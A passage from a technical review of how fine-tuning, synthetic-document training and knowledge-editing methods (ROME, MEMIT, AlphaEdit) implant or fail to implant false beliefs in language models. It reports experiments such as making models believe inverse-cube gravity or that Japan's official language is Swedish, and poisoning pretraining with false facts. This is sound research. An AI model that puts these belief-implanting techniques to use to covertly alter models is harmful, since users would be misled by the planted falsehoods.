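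*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that surprising text changes a model more. The researchers trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each with a keyword in a particular setting. Each text replaced one of the eight examples in a training batch, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. One text about hurricanes, with the keyword "vermilion", ended by saying that people most often associate joy with that colour. They then measured "priming", how many times more probable the keyword became, on average, after otherwise unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is".

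The keyword's probability in its text was the best predictor of priming among eight simple measurements taken before training. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, while more probable ones caused very little. The pattern held in three families of models. After learning the vermilion text, a model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion.

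The large change that surprising text causes can therefore affect unrelated topics. Nothing in the text about joy implies that water is vermilion. The priming score is also a ratio, so a keyword can become 100 times as likely and still be improbable. Sun and colleagues reduced priming by 50% to 95% with two methods, one of which discards the largest changes to the weights. The models still learned the texts, so unwanted spread is evidently separable to some degree from learning the text itself.

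### Do extreme priors move more?

An experiment with two smaller Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, seems to contradict the idea that strong priors resist change. It used SDF to implant three false claims: the cake recipe, the 2024 discovery of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, and the claim that arithmetic results depend on location. A truth probe measured belief, so the "prior" here is the probe's reading before training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

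For each claim, the experiment tracked 20 related statements that should become more likely, 20 negations of them and 20 unrelated control statements. If astronomers had discovered a dwarf planet in 2024, for example, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025. The related statements with the lowest priors rose most, and the negations with the highest priors fell most. Spearman's rank correlation between prior and change, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged −0.67 for the related statements and −0.39 for the negations.

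The average readings for the three implanted claims show how this can fit with the results of Slocum and colleagues. The last column gives the change in log-odds.

| Claim | Model | Before | After | Change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | 0.27 | 0.80 | +0.53 | +2.4 |
| Cakes | 8B | 0.09 | 0.47 | +0.38 | +2.2 |
| Arithmetic | 3B | 0.68 | 0.89 | +0.21 | +1.3 |
| Arithmetic | 8B | 0.40 | 0.94 | +0.54 | +3.2 |
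| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 | 0.99 | +0.05 | +1.8 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 | 0.94 | +0.09 | +1.0 |

In both models, the dwarf planet claim started with the highest probability and rose least, partly because it had almost no room to rise. The cake claim started and finished lowest. A claim with a low prior can therefore rise a lot and still finish low. Three claims can only illustrate this, and the cake claim also had the fewest documents (40,000, against 60,000 for the dwarf planet and 80,000 for arithmetic).

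The correlations between prior and change need some caution, because the change is the later reading minus the prior, so the prior enters both quantities. A reading that happens to be too low the first time tends to be higher the second time even if the belief hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean. If the readings before and after training had the same spread and were uncorrelated, the correlation between prior and change would be about −0.7. The reported −0.67 is therefore not enough by itself to show that extreme beliefs are easier to move.

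The control statements are better evidence because they had the same two readings and showed no systematic trend. Random error in the probe therefore probably isn't the main cause, unless the controls started with fewer extreme readings.

Training may also have blurred the model's general distinction between true and false, which would pull extreme readings towards the middle. The experiment included 40 obviously true or false statements, such as "Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*". In the 8B model, the gap between the average readings for true and false statements fell from 0.88 to 0.78 after training on cakes, 0.73 after the dwarf planet and 0.67 after arithmetic. Fitting a new probe to the trained model didn't restore the gap.

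Training on content that isn't false may also cause this blurring. Training on mathematical reasoning reduced the gap to 0.75, although training on neutral dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations left it unchanged. Blurring explains little of the rise in the implanted claims. In the 8B model trained on cakes, the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while obviously false statements rose only from 0.02 to 0.04.

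Sutradhar and Roger found a related loss by a different method. They asked models whether things were real or fictional, and compared the probability of "real" for 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented substance called orrenite. SDF on a single false claim made models worse at telling real things from invented ones. The model trained to believe claims in its prompt kept most of this ability. Its training documents covered many claims, including some true ones.

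None of these readings measures robustness, because the Llama 3 experiment didn't test whether the new beliefs survived challenges. Distance moved, final position and robustness are separate quantities, and a claim can score well on one and badly on another, as cubic gravity did.

### When a strong prior gives way

Light training can remove a strong prior's influence if the model already has the means to find the right answer. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) studied simple tasks that Llama 3 8B gets wrong because the correct answer is an uncommon word or number. In one, the model had to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. It worked out every letter of "infidel" correctly and then wrote "infield". When it counted letters, it favoured multiples of ten.

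The researchers fine-tuned the model with small adapters on 2,000 to 8,000 examples and tested it only on answers absent from the training data. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 99.2% on ciphers and from 12.8% to 97.5% on forming acronyms. On counting it rose from 11.5% to 37.5%, or to 72.3% when they trained only the best single layer. After fine-tuning, counting errors became more common as sequences grew longer, and the preference for round numbers disappeared. Even instructing the model not to rely on prior knowledge raised accuracy to 49.2% on counting and 46.3% on acronyms, though it barely helped with ciphers.

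These priors concern which strings are common rather than what the world is like, but comparing them with beliefs is still useful. In the cipher task, the model's own working supports the unlikely answer. With cubic gravity, the rest of the model's knowledge supports the answer that training is meant to replace. A new claim's low starting probability may therefore be less of an obstacle than the knowledge that contradicts it.

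Heavy training can also overturn basic facts that the rest of the model's knowledge supports. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, on texts about 52 well-established facts. Each fact had a credible false alternative, such as Marseille for the capital of France or the tiger for the fastest animal. The texts imitated encyclopaedias, news reports, forum posts and other styles. The researchers varied the share of texts that gave the false answer, then sorted the models' answers into correct, false and neither.

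| Share of texts with the false answer | Share of false answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of answers that were neither correct nor false stayed mostly between 25% and 35%, so training replaced true answers with false ones and didn't just make the models less certain. When half the texts were false, a model with no earlier knowledge should have given the true and false answers about equally often. The false answer appeared in about 30% of responses and the true one probably in somewhat more, which suggests earlier knowledge still had some effect. Earlier knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones.

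The changes were often abrupt. When all the texts were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays latent until repetition reaches a threshold. A simpler possibility, based on the log-odds calculation, is that the preference moves steadily for a long time but the answer flips only when the preference crosses zero.

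In the first 300 steps of these experiments, models could justify their new false answers coherently, for example by explaining that helium has four protons (it has two). After more than 1,000 steps, they still gave the false answers, but their justifications broke down into loops and fragments.

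## How familiar the subject is and how long the model was trained

A model can give a claim a low probability because it has learned a different answer, or because it hasn't learned any answer. In an invented example, a model gives a probability of 0.0001 both to "gravity follows an inverse cube law" and to "the catalogue code for ataxia is HP:0001251". For gravity, nearly all the remaining probability goes to the inverse square law. For ataxia, it is spread over thousands of other codes, none of them likely. Training therefore has a rival answer to displace only in the gravity case.

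The prior that Slocum and colleagues measured doesn't show how familiar a subject is to the model, because a model that knows nothing about either the true or the false option gives each a probability of about one half. Their claims about events after the training cutoff came close to this case, and models adopted them readily, but the claims concerned familiar subjects. A model that has read nothing about December 2024 has still read a great deal about Assad, Syria and failed uprisings. When the subject is unfamiliar, a fact can be hard to learn even if nothing the model knows contradicts it.

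### Facts a model half knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unknown facts more slowly than facts that agree with what they already know. They also found that models become more likely to make things up as they learn the unknown facts. Researchers have since investigated why some unknown facts take much longer to learn than others.

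Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 entries from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue that gives every sign of disease a numerical code. Training made 20 passes through the data, each including five wordings of every entry. After each pass, the researchers tested the model on all 800 codes, taking its most probable answer for each. Before training, it got 22 right.

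They also looked for latent knowledge, which a model produces sometimes but not reliably. For each term they sampled 50 answers according to the model's own probabilities, and counted the term as latently known if at least one answer was correct. On average, the model needed 2.9 passes to learn the codes of these terms and 11.4 to learn those of the other terms. Among the latently known terms, those with correct answers in at least 10% of the samples took 1.0 pass and the rest took 3.4.

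Some of this gap arises because unfamiliar codes start further from a probability of 0.5. If a model guessed evenly among the catalogue's 18,961 codes, the right one would have a probability of about 0.00005. A code that turns up once in 50 samples has a probability of about 0.02. In the log-odds calculation used above for unlikely claims, the first code would need about 2.2 times as many steps as the second to reach 0.5. The measured ratio was 3.9, so starting probability may not explain the whole gap, although the calculation is crude and treats a code of several tokens as a single choice. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi suggest that a weak association narrows the search to a few candidates, while a model without one has to find the right code among thousands.

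Familiarity with a subject didn't speed up learning by itself. The researchers counted how often each term and each code appears in medical papers. Codes that appear more often were learned faster, but the frequency of the term made no significant difference. A model that has read the word "ataxia" many times may therefore learn its code no faster than the code for a rarer term.

After 100 exposures to each entry, the model had still not learned 28% of the codes, even though none of them contradicted anything it knew. The study used a single learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and more training might have taught the model the rest. Still, the result shows that having no prior belief doesn't make a fact easy to learn. It doesn't show how latent knowledge would affect learning a false claim that competes with a strong existing belief.

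The training also made the model forget some facts it already knew. In a second experiment, with codes for gene functions, the model knew 43 codes at the start and got 24 of them wrong at some point during training. At any given time, the model was about 90% less likely to forget a code that was in the training data than one that was not. Latent knowledge had made learning faster but did not measurably protect against forgetting, though 43 codes are too few to rule out a modest effect.

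### Well-known and less well-known subjects

In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) studied subjects that models already know to different degrees. They chose 50 people and 50 places, half of them mentioned very often in a large pretraining dataset and half less often. They then trained three models for ten passes on 9,171 recent versions of Wikipedia pages that mention these entities. After each pass, they asked ten questions about every entity and measured recall, the share of the words in the correct answer that appeared in the model's answer. An entity counted as learned if its average recall reached 60%, and as forgotten if that average later fell below 60%.

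Entities kept crossing this line in both directions. With ordinary LoRA training, the average recall of OLMo 7B, an open model, rose from 41% to 45% after two passes, then fell to 35% after ten. In the tenth pass alone, four entities rose above the line and seven fell below it. The model's predictions of the training text kept improving even as recall fell, so the decline didn't show up in the loss.

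Mousavi and colleagues conclude that models learn and forget frequent entities in cycles and hardly learn less frequent ones. Their averages support the first conclusion better than the second. The table gives recall before training, at the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), and when the untrained model had the right Wikipedia page in its prompt.

| Model | Entities | Before training | Best checkpoint | Page in prompt |
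|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Frequent | 49% | 56% | 64% |
| OLMo 7B | Less frequent | 33% | 42% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Frequent | 60% | 63% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Less frequent | 44% | 47% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Frequent | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Less frequent | 22% | 33% | 58% |

In all three models, recall rose about as much for the less frequent entities as for the frequent ones. Fewer of the less frequent entities crossed the 60% line, partly because they started further below it. Even these entities, which included Theresa May and Rafael Nadal, each appeared in at least 1,000 documents, so the experiment can't show what happens with subjects that are rare in a model's training data. The questions also covered whole Wikipedia pages, including facts the models could already recall, so the scores don't measure only what the models newly learned.

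The last column shows a real disadvantage for less frequent entities. The questions about them weren't much harder, since the gap between the two groups nearly closed or reversed when the page was in the prompt. The models could use the information when they read it, but they couldn't recall much of it after training.

More training didn't help. The researchers trained the smallest model for 100 passes on just the 100 main pages. Recall peaked at about 38% between the third and fifth passes, then fell to between 20% and 23%, below its starting level of 30%. Scores on unrelated tests of reasoning and knowledge also fell, from 50% to below 30%. Some of the forgetting may therefore be general damage to the model, which a gentler training method might avoid. However, when the researchers penalised the model for departing from its original predictions, it kept its other abilities but learned almost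 nothing.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models on Wikipedia and labelled every mention of every entity to relate learning to frequency more exactly. Over the course of training, their largest model, with 1 billion weights, both learned and forgot more of the frequent facts than of the rarer ones. Pretraining can therefore produce cycles like those that Mousavi and colleagues saw in further training.

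Gottesman and colleagues also tested how easily a prompt could override a fact. They gave the model a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and counted it as a success if the model answered "Rome". At an early checkpoint, this worked in 58% to 78% of cases. After about one pass through Wikipedia, facts whose subject and true answer often appear together had become much harder to override. Facts that the model had alternately got right and wrong during training were easier to override.

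The model accepted a false answer more readily when that answer rarely appeared with the subject in the training data, which is surprising if only plausibility matters. Perhaps a model trained on many texts that mention France and Rome together has also learned how they are related, and so has more information that conflicts with Rome being the capital. Familiarity could then make the model more resistant to the false claim even when it makes the claim's wording more predictable.

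These were changes to the prompt, however, and changes to the weights may have different effects. When Churina and colleagues trained models on false texts, common facts shifted more than specialised ones. Familiarity seems to protect a fact against a contrary prompt, but it is unclear whether it also protects a fact against training.

### When surprising text spreads too far

A surprising text can be easy to memorise and still have unwanted effects elsewhere, as Sun and colleagues' vermilion text did. Less probable keywords spread more than more probable ones after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training batches apart. This pattern was much weaker when the researchers put the texts in the prompt instead of training on them.

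To test whether the surprise itself causes the spread, the researchers rewrote texts so that intermediate descriptions led up to the keyword. A passage about vermilion might first mention a bright red pigment, which makes the word less unexpected. This "stepping-stone" method cut the spread by a median of 75% in PaLM 2, a Google model, and by 50% in Gemma and Llama models. The researchers had picked the 48 texts that spread most, and such extreme cases might have scored lower on a second try anyway. But two other ways of expanding the texts, simple rewording and spelling out logical consequences, reduced the spread less, which suggests that lowering the surprise made a difference.

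The second remedy changes the training instead of the text. Methods that simplify a model's updates usually keep the largest changes to the weights and drop the rest. Sun and colleagues instead dropped only the largest 8%. In PaLM 2, this cut the spread by a median of 96%. The model still learned the texts, and it predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. The method also worked in Gemma and Llama.

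Nobody has explained why it works. One guess is that memorising a surprising text takes a large change in probability, which then affects other contexts. This fits PaLM 2, where memorisation and spread grew together over the first five training steps, but not Gemma or Llama, where they did not.

In this study, a text counted as learned if the keyword became more probable after the text's original wording. This doesn't test whether the model would use the claim sensibly or defend it. The most implausible claims of Slocum and colleagues did badly when models were tested on defending them, although some appeared in answers to questions on distant topics. A model can therefore apply a surprising claim too widely and still defend it poorly. So a claim's appearance in many answers is good evidence of belief only if those answers follow from the claim, as a bakery's safety rules follow from hotter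 ovens.

### Does longer pretraining make a model harder to change?

Models may also differ in general plasticity, meaning how readily their beliefs and behaviour change under a given amount of training. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared checkpoints from different stages of the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Each checkpoint was trained further on medical abstracts and on 130 paragraphs about fictional entities, each shown ten times. Later checkpoints learned less about the fictional entities and lost more of their performance on six general tests. Checkpoints from about halfway through pretraining had the best overall scores after the further training.

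Their explanation concerns the feed-forward layers, parts of the network that seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. Such a layer holds a set of vectors *v*₁, *v*₂, … and adds them up with coefficients that depend on the input:

output = *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₘ*v*ₘ

Let *p*ᵢ be the average share of the total that coefficient *i* contributes, ignoring its sign. The layer's knowledge entropy is

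*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

If four vectors are used equally, *H* is ln 4, or 1.39. If one vector has a share of 97% and the others 1% each, *H* is only 0.17. Knowledge entropy fell steadily during pretraining, so later checkpoints relied on fewer vectors. Training changes a vector more when its coefficient is larger, so if a few vectors have much larger coefficients than the rest, new facts are likely to overwrite old ones in those vectors.

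Knowledge entropy correlated at 0.94 with learning and at −0.96 with forgetting, but anything that changes steadily during pretraining would correlate with both. Kim and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. When they boosted the less active half of the vectors in the final checkpoint, the model learned more and forgot less. It still did worse than a mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy, so entropy can be only part of the cause.

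Springer, Goyal and colleagues report a related problem in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They fine-tuned two checkpoints of OLMo 1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but more than 2% worse on several standard tests afterwards. OLMo 7B showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

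Experiments by Springer and colleagues suggest that long pretraining makes models harder to fine-tune because they become fragile, not because their weights resist change. When the researchers added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, those with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text. They then fine-tuned models with 30 million weights on six tasks, choosing the best learning rate for each. With very long pretraining, performance on the new task eventually declined in two of the six cases, while prediction of ordinary web text, which reflects what the models already knew, declined in four.

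Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace this fragility to the way pretraining ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end. To see why this matters, suppose the loss near its minimum is ½λ*w*², where *w* is a weight's distance from its best value and λ is the sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves. A training step with learning rate η changes the distance to

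*w*′ = (1 − ηλ)*w*

If the learning rate η times the sharpness λ is greater than 2, every step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle in a region that sharp. At a learning rate of 0.001, the limit on sharpness is 2,000. Lowering the rate to 0.0001 raises the limit to 20,000, which lets the model settle in a much sharper region. Fine-tuning at a higher rate can then push the model out of that region.

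Real models are far more complicated, but the pattern held in SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights. Its sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell, and forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation. The number of pretraining tokens may matter too, since Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero for all their small models and still found that the ones pretrained for longer were more fragile.

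Rofin and colleagues call such models more plastic because they learn new things and forget old ones more easily. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that later checkpoints learn less. The learning rate may explain part of the difference, since steps that are too large for a sharp model can disrupt new learning as well as old knowledge. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern at three learning rates, but a lower rate might still have changed the result.

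In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) report more direct evidence of lost plasticity. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full rotation, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which wasn't among the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell. At first, training on other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually all of them began to learn it more slowly. In the three smallest models they tested this way, the same slowdown occurred when all eight languages were mixed together throughout.

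Larger models held out longer. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was roughly

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.83

where *P* is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with 7 billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens, but this is an extrapolation to more than 20 times the size of the largest model tested. The changes in learning speed were also small, on the order of a few percent or less for most models, and learning a language is a different task from giving up a belief.

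Loss of plasticity can't explain why the golf claim took hold and the gravity claim did not, because both experiments started from the same model with the same pretraining. It could explain why one model is easier to change than another. The learning rate may affect how well an implanted claim displaces older knowledge. Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest rate that still fits the new data, because it preserves more of what the model knew. If the implanted claim is false, the preserved knowledge may include facts that contradict it.

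## How a belief is tied to other knowledge, and why edits to single facts fail

Knowledge that training leaves in place can undermine an implanted claim, because facts imply other facts. If Dustin Johnson had turned down LIV Golf, some tournament results and prize money would be different, but little else would. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, textbook accounts of orbits, tides and satellites would need rewriting. Researchers can study these ties directly through knowledge editing, which changes a model's answer about one fact and is meant to leave everything else unchanged.

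### Overwriting one entry in a memory

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), one of the best-known locate-and-edit methods. To locate facts, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which usually kept the model from predicting the correct answer, here "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run, then measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

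Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network accounted for most of this effect.

A feed-forward layer computes coefficients from its input and uses them to weight stored vectors, which form the columns of a matrix *W*. ROME treats the coefficients as a key, *k*, and the matrix as a memory. Multiplying the two gives a value, *v* = *Wk*. On this view, the key for "Japan" retrieves a value that contains the model's knowledge about Japan. An edit then takes three steps.

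1. Find the key. The algorithm runs the model on short random openings that end in the subject, "Japan", and averages the layer's coefficients at the subject's last token. Call this average *k*₁.
2. Find the value. With the weights fixed, the algorithm searches for an output, *v*₁, that makes the new answer as probable as possible. A penalty discourages changes to the way the model continues "Japan is a".
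3. Change the matrix so that *k*₁ retrieves *v*₁ and other keys retrieve nearly the same values as before.

The third step has an exact solution:

*W′* = *W* + (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁)(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ / *n*, where *n* = (*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k*₁

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions keys usually take. The added matrix has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. For any other key *k*, the formula gives

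*W′k* = *Wk* + *a*(*v*₁ − *Wk*₁), where *a* = (*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k* / *n*

The number *a* is the share of the edit that also reaches the other key. For Japan's own key, *a* is 1. To see how *C* protects other keys, suppose each key has only two numbers, *k*₁ is (1, 1), and ordinary text uses the first direction 100 times as heavily as the second, so *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A key of (1, 0) then receives 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the change. Without *C*, it would receive half.

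*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits many facts at once. ROME forces the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that this relaxation allows a direct solution for a whole batch of facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds stricter protection. It collects the keys of knowledge to preserve in a matrix *K*₀ and computes a projection *P* for which *PK*₀ = 0. It then allows only changes of the form *ΔP*, so that

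(*W* + *ΔP*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

The protected keys retrieve the same values after any edit, but this guarantee covers only the sampled keys. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and tested it on neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same. The score on these facts fell from 89% to 69%, close to the figure in the original paper.

### What an edit to Japan leaves in place

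Collections of test edits contain some very implausible claims. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The official language of Japan is Swedish". ROME would take the key for "Japan" and solve for a value that makes "Swedish" the likely next word.

The formula suggests that the edit may leave related knowledge unchanged. "Japanese schoolchildren learn to write in" produces a different key from Japan's because the last token of its subject is "schoolchildren". "The signs at Shinjuku station are in" and "Haruki Murakami writes his novels in" also produce different keys. If these keys are sufficiently different from Japan's, *a* is close to zero for all three prompts, and the model still answers "Japanese". It would then say that Japan's language is Swedish, but that its schoolchildren, station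 signs and novelists use Japanese.

The edit may not work in reverse. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits because they have different subjects. Answering "Which Asian country has Swedish as its official language?" would start from the key for Swedish, which the edit did not target.

Protecting other keys makes this worse. The algorithm treats the fact that Japanese children learn kanji as unrelated knowledge to preserve, just like the height of the Eiffel Tower. An editor that protected other knowledge perfectly would also protect every fact that contradicts the edit. Such an editor would do well on the usual tests, which check that the new answer appears and that other answers stay the same.

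### Early tests of consequences and pressure

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edits change the facts that follow from them. One of their illustrations adds a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, for the musician Prince. They ask six kinds of question about such an edit:

- whether facts that follow by logic have changed, for example that Prince is now Carminowe's sibling;
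- whether the model can combine the edit with facts about the new person, such as the profession of Prince's sibling;
- whether it can reach the edit from another subject, such as the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince;
- whether the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson";
- whether the model still knows Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson;
- whether facts that shouldn't change, such as the name of Prince's mother, have stayed the same.

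Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded on the direct question, and only test questions that relied on facts the model already got right. Even so, editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% correct answers, depending on the model and the set of facts. Questions that used an alias were easy, with at least 87% answered correctly. Questions about logical consequences were much harder, especially for popular subjects. When ROME was used to edit GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, 54% of the answers about logical consequences were correct for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit.

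In samples of 200 wrong answers from each of three models edited with ROME, only 20% to 27% were the old answer. In the rest, the model declined to answer or gave some other false or irrelevant answer. So edits also damage some of the knowledge that a model would need to work out their consequences.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the model. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored an average of 29 points higher than ROME. This fits the generality results for prompted models, which could reason from a false claim they had just read but often dropped it when challenged.

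*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found that conversation could bring back a model's original answer after an edit. The researchers used MEMIT to make 50 successful edits, one at a time, to Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 then played a user who approached each edited fact through related topics without mentioning the new answer. In 38% of cases, the model first gave the new answer, then denied it and returned to the original one. In another 22%, it denied the new answer and settled on neither answer.

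One edit trained a model to name the biologist Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery*, a novel by Stephen King. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model correctly described him as a biologist, and then its answers about who had written the book became confused. The edit had left the model's other knowledge about Dawkins intact, and that knowledge made the new claim implausible.

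Ma and colleagues also varied the questions. The table shows how often a Llama model with 7 billion weights gave the new answer on one dataset.

| Question | ROME | MEMIT | New fact in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Direct, after a passage about the subject | 55.7% | 81.2% | 93.2% |
| Fill in a blank, after the same passage | 24.7% | 43.9% | 98.3% |
| After the user expresses doubt | 16.9% | 24.2% | 1.3% |

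The researchers had removed the original answer from the passages, so the models weren't copying it. Related facts alone weakened the edits. Doubt almost eliminated the prompted answers and weakened the edits only slightly less.

A third study from that period, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu's *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (2024), examined how implausible the new fact was. They defined the "perplexingness" of a new answer as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it before the edit, and compared this with the same quantity after the edit. Across three models and four methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, the two were always positively correlated on a standard set of counterfactuals, but the correlation ranged from 0.06, which explains less than 1% of the variation, to 0.64.

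The weakest correlations came from ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J, the largest of the three models. That makes sense, because these methods solve for whatever value produces the required answer, however unlikely that answer was before the edit. They can therefore make the model state an implausible fact comparatively easily, and the difficulty appears only when other knowledge is involved, which this study didn't test.

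Ge and colleagues also built 99 chains of categories, such as British Shorthair, cat and animal. Models gave higher perplexity to false claims about the broader categories, such as "a cat is a kind of plant", than to claims such as "a British Shorthair is a kind of dog". More facts presumably depend on cats being animals, so here too it is hard to separate a false claim's low prior from the number of other facts tied to the belief it contradicts.

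### Editing under realistic conditions

Even for direct questions, published success rates were too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (the correct answer is the photographer Horacio Coppola). On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier work.

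Much of the gap came from a testing practice called teacher forcing. Suppose the correct answer has four tokens and the edited model gets the first one wrong. In normal use, it continues from its own mistake. Under teacher forcing, the test replaces the wrong token with the right one before asking for the second. If the model then gets the other three right, it scores 75% for an answer it would not have given on its own. Earlier tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any later errors.

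Results varied widely around the average, depending on the method. On Llama 3 8B, with the same questions, ROME scored 98.7% under the old test and 69.1% under the realistic one. GRACE, which stores edits in an added memory, fell from 99.9% to 1.8%, mainly because its edited models gave the right answer and then wrote something false. ROME and MEMIT can therefore change the direct answer to a simple question more often than not when they make only one edit.

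Making many edits in succession is harder. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already reported that ROME and MEMIT lose earlier edits and disturb other facts more as edits accumulate. In Yang and colleagues' tests, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits.

AlphaEdit does better than the six methods. Suresh and Hariharan confirmed that its performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. Its advantage was uneven on newer model families, and many edits weakened the models' general abilities and their refusal of unsafe requests. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, which is easier than writing the new answer unaided. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that existing methods often still score well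 under teacher forcing but do substantially worse when the model has to continue from its own words.

Slocum and colleagues split the description of each false world into single-sentence facts, turned each sentence into an edit, and used AlphaEdit to make all the edits to one model. The edited model did poorly on nearly every test of belief depth. Often, it had learned one aspect of the claim but not a coherent account of it. Writing many versions of each edit did not consistently improve the results.

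Part of the problem is that the claims don't fit the edit format. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short enough to edit, but it doesn't identify the amendment. Adding "2022", "Kansas" and "abortion" identifies it, but then the activation at the end of the subject, to which the edit attaches the new value, carries information about the whole phrase. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit as a tool for correcting simple facts, though it is still a fair test of whether many small edits add up to a belief.

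Small size probably doesn't explain why these edits fail. Slocum and colleagues also trained rank-1 adapters on synthetic documents. After one pass through the documents, the rank-1 adapters did much worse than the usual rank-64 adapters, but after ten passes they implanted beliefs strongly. The comparison with ROME is loose, since adapters usually change many matrices and ROME changes one. Still, simple changes to the weights can implant a belief if the training data are rich enough.

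### When a model reasons about an edit

Gao and colleagues tested edited versions of Qwen3-32B with and without step-by-step reasoning. One of their datasets contains plausible updates, such as a company appointing an invented person as its chief executive. Another contains implausible counterfactuals, like the one about Japan and Swedish. For each fact, they asked direct questions and indirect ones that required combining the new fact with others.

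Locate-and-edit methods failed on indirect questions even when the facts were plausible. AlphaEdit scored 96.5% on direct questions about the realistic updates, but 4.3% on indirect ones. When the model reasoned before answering, its score on the direct questions fell to 17.5%. An edit tuned to produce an answer immediately after one kind of sentence may have little effect when the model first writes several paragraphs in its own words.

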